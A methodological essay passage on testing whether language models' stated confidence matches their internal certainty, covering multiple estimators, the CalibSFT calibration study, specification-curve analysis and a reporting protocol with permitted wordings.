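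To show that internal and expressed certainty differ, a study needs more than one measure of each. It would be good evidence of a mismatch if two internal measures from different families had a correlation of 0.60, two measures of expression had a correlation of 0.55, and the correlations between internal and expressed measures were all below 0.20. But if the two internal measures had a correlation of only 0.15 with each other, their equally weak correlations with the expressed measures could be due to flaws in the internal measures. Measures of expression can have the same problem. Ghosh and colleagues found that three ways of asking for confidence barely correlated with one another.

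Two methods can be more or less independent. Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity on a continuum, from agreement between very similar methods to agreement between very different ones. Comparing two sets of samples from one prompt tests reliability. Sampling and a probe trained to predict agreement among samples are less similar, but the probe has still learned from the sampling score. Comparing sampling with a probe trained on other information would be a stronger test.

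*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts this approach to 56 AI benchmarks, testing whether benchmarks for the same ability rank models more similarly than benchmarks for different abilities do. It calculates confidence intervals by resampling whole families of models, because related models tend to get similar scores. A study of faithfulness that tests five versions of Qwen should do the same, since they provide much less evidence than five unrelated models would.

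### A result tested with three estimators

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, from September 2026, illustrates both the value and the limits of using several estimators. It introduces CalibSFT, a round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning that teaches a model to use a wider range of confidence values. The researchers sampled 50 responses to each training question. They set the target confidence for each response by averaging the share of the 50 that were correct with that response's own score, which was 1 if it was correct and 0 if it was not.

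Tests of the method covered eight sets of mathematics problems and eight sets of general reasoning questions, and used three confidence scores. The table shows the mean ECE, in percentage points, for a model trained with one form of reinforcement learning, without and with CalibSFT.

| Confidence score | Mathematics | General reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 14.5 → 8.6 | 31.2 → 18.2 |
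| Token probability | 15.0 → 10.1 | 30.5 → 19.3 |
| Self-consistency | 17.6 → 9.7 | 30.5 → 18.2 |

AUROC also improved in all six comparisons. All three scores use the model's stated confidence, so these results are not confirmation by three separate families of estimator. The token-probability score averages over the possible first decimal digits of the stated figure and does not use the probability of the answer. The self-consistency score finds the most common answer among several samples and averages the confidence stated with it.

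Suppose two of four samples give the answer 12, with stated confidences of 0.90 and 0.80, and the other two give 15 and 17. The study's self-consistency score is 0.85, but ordinary agreement is 0.50. If the model stated higher confidence without changing its answers, the study's score would rise and agreement would stay the same.

The three scores are good evidence that the improvement doesn't depend on one way of reading the stated figure, but they aren't independent evidence about the model's internal certainty. Because the researchers compared the scores with correct answers, the results concern calibration, not faithfulness. To test faithfulness, they could compare the stated figures with ordinary agreement or the probability of the answer, before and after CalibSFT.

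### Reporting every defensible choice

A study of faithfulness involves many choices besides the estimator. Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015) observe in *Specification Curve* that analytic choices can be "simultaneously defensible, arbitrary, and motivated". They propose specification-curve analysis, which involves identifying all the reasonable and non-redundant ways to analyse the data, plotting every result, and testing the results jointly.

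Suppose a study could use four estimators, two judges of decisiveness, two prompts, and two ways of handling refusals, which makes 32 combinations. The researcher calculates the correlation between expressed and internal certainty for each combination, plots the results from lowest to highest, and marks the choices behind each. If the correlations range from 0.05 to 0.55, and all the high ones come from logit-based estimators, the choice of estimator explains the disagreement. If every estimator produces both high and low correlations, but all the high ones come from one prompt, the prompt is the more likely explanation.

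The 32 correlations use many of the same answers, so they are not independent tests. To test them jointly, a researcher can shuffle the decisiveness ratings among the answers, recalculate all 32 correlations, and repeat this many times. The researcher can then compare the median of the real correlations with the medians from the shuffled data.

*Specification curve analysis* (2020), the later journal article on the method, applied it to three published findings about discrimination against distinctively Black names and the effect of giving hurricanes male or female names. One finding was robust, one was weak, and one was not robust at all. Gani and colleagues' comparison is a small version of such an analysis in research on language models. The choice of estimator changed which of two models seemed more faithful.

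Researchers shouldn't judge a conclusion by counting the combinations that support it, because some combinations may be nearly the same. With three slightly different sampling scores and one probe, a result that holds only for sampling would look 75% robust. Researchers should also leave out combinations that contain mistakes. If Ghafouri and colleagues did use the probability that a statement was true as the model's certainty in its verdict, the score should be corrected, and the two versions shouldn't be reported as equally reasonable.

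### Objections to using several measures

Disagreement between estimators often doesn't matter because some are worse than others, and including a bad one would make a sound result look fragile. *A Traveler's Guide to the Multiverse* (Del Giudice and Gangestad, 2021) offers a framework for evaluating analytic decisions in this kind of study. For certainty, researchers could exclude an estimator for a defect they can demonstrate without looking at the model's wording, such as a score that doesn't rise when they give the model a passage containing the answer. They shouldn't exclude one for matching the wording poorly, which is what Liu and colleagues did in *MetaFaith*.

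The evaluation method can also make it hard to tell which estimator is worse. Merdjanovska and colleagues compared five confidence scores by discarding the least confident answers first, plotting the accuracy of those that remained, and measuring the area under each curve. One score, agreement among four samples, takes so few values that its curve has only a few points. Agreement ranked first, at 0.808, when they joined the points with straight lines, but last, at 0.683, when they used steps, which represent the thresholds actually available. The token-probability score was 0.723 both times. Steps are the better choice, and researchers who used straight lines could have rejected the wrong estimators.

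Using more measures also gives researchers more opportunities to report only the result they like. If a model's wording were unrelated to five independent certainty scores, the chance of at least one statistically significant correlation at the 5% level would be about 23%. Real estimators overlap, so the chance would usually be lower. Researchers can reduce the risk by naming their main estimator in advance and reporting all the others. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* also identifies which analyses were added after the original plan. Reporting only one estimator doesn't solve the problem, because readers can't tell whether the researchers tried four others first.

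Closed models often limit researchers to stated confidence and sampling. Researchers can approximate P(True) by asking the model many times whether its answer is true and calculating the share of yes replies. With 100 replies, the standard error is at most 0.05, but this score relies on sampling, as does agreement between sampled answers. Researchers could also test whether sampling and token probabilities support the same conclusion in open models. If they do, a sampling result for a closed model is more plausible, though still unconfirmed.

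One measure can be enough for a narrow practical purpose. In the CalibSFT study, a small model answered mathematics questions and passed those on which it stated low confidence to a stronger model. The study allowed accuracy to fall by up to 2 percentage points compared with sending every question to the stronger model. For one training method, CalibSFT reduced the share of questions passed on from 82.9% to 33.3%. Stated confidence was useful here because it predicted errors, whether or not it matched the model's internal certainty.

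Even then, the measure has to be tested in the setting where people will use it. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) studied models working on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently do better than a baseline that used only the step number. Combining all stages of the task also hid overconfidence that appeared only late. A developer who needs to know when to stop an agent should therefore check its confidence separately at early and late steps.

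### A short protocol

For a claim about faithfulness, these checks can be combined as follows:

1. Define the quantity of interest, such as how often the model would repeat its answer. Choose a main estimator and at least one from another family before looking at the results.
2. Apply all the measures to the same answers, with the same prompt and the same reasoning setting.
3. Repeat each measurement and report its reliability.
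4. Plot the scores separately for each model and question set. Test more difficult questions if internal certainty hardly varies.
5. Compare the results with a simulated faithful model and with shuffled ratings.
6. Report correlations and gaps separately for every estimator, along with the effects of other defensible choices.

The conclusion should then be no broader than the results allow.

| Result | Wording it permits |
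|---|---|
| Reliable internal measures from different families agree with one another, but all correlate weakly with the wording | "On these questions, the model's wording is a poor guide to its internal certainty." |
| The wording correlates with one estimator but not another | "The wording follows token probabilities but not agreement among samples." |
| Correlations are strong, but the text is more certain than every estimator indicates after rescaling, by more than noise can explain | "The wording distinguishes more certain answers from less certain ones but overstates certainty overall." |
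| The direction of the gap changes with the estimator or scale | "The study does not establish whether the model overstates or understates its certainty." |
| The correlation is weak, but the scores are unreliable or internal certainty hardly varies | "The study could not tell whether wording and certainty are related." |
| Only sampling was available, and the gap is larger than noise can explain | "The text sounds more certain than the agreement among the model's samples indicates." |
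| The researchers compared the wording only with correct answers | "The model's wording is overconfident", but not "unfaithful". |
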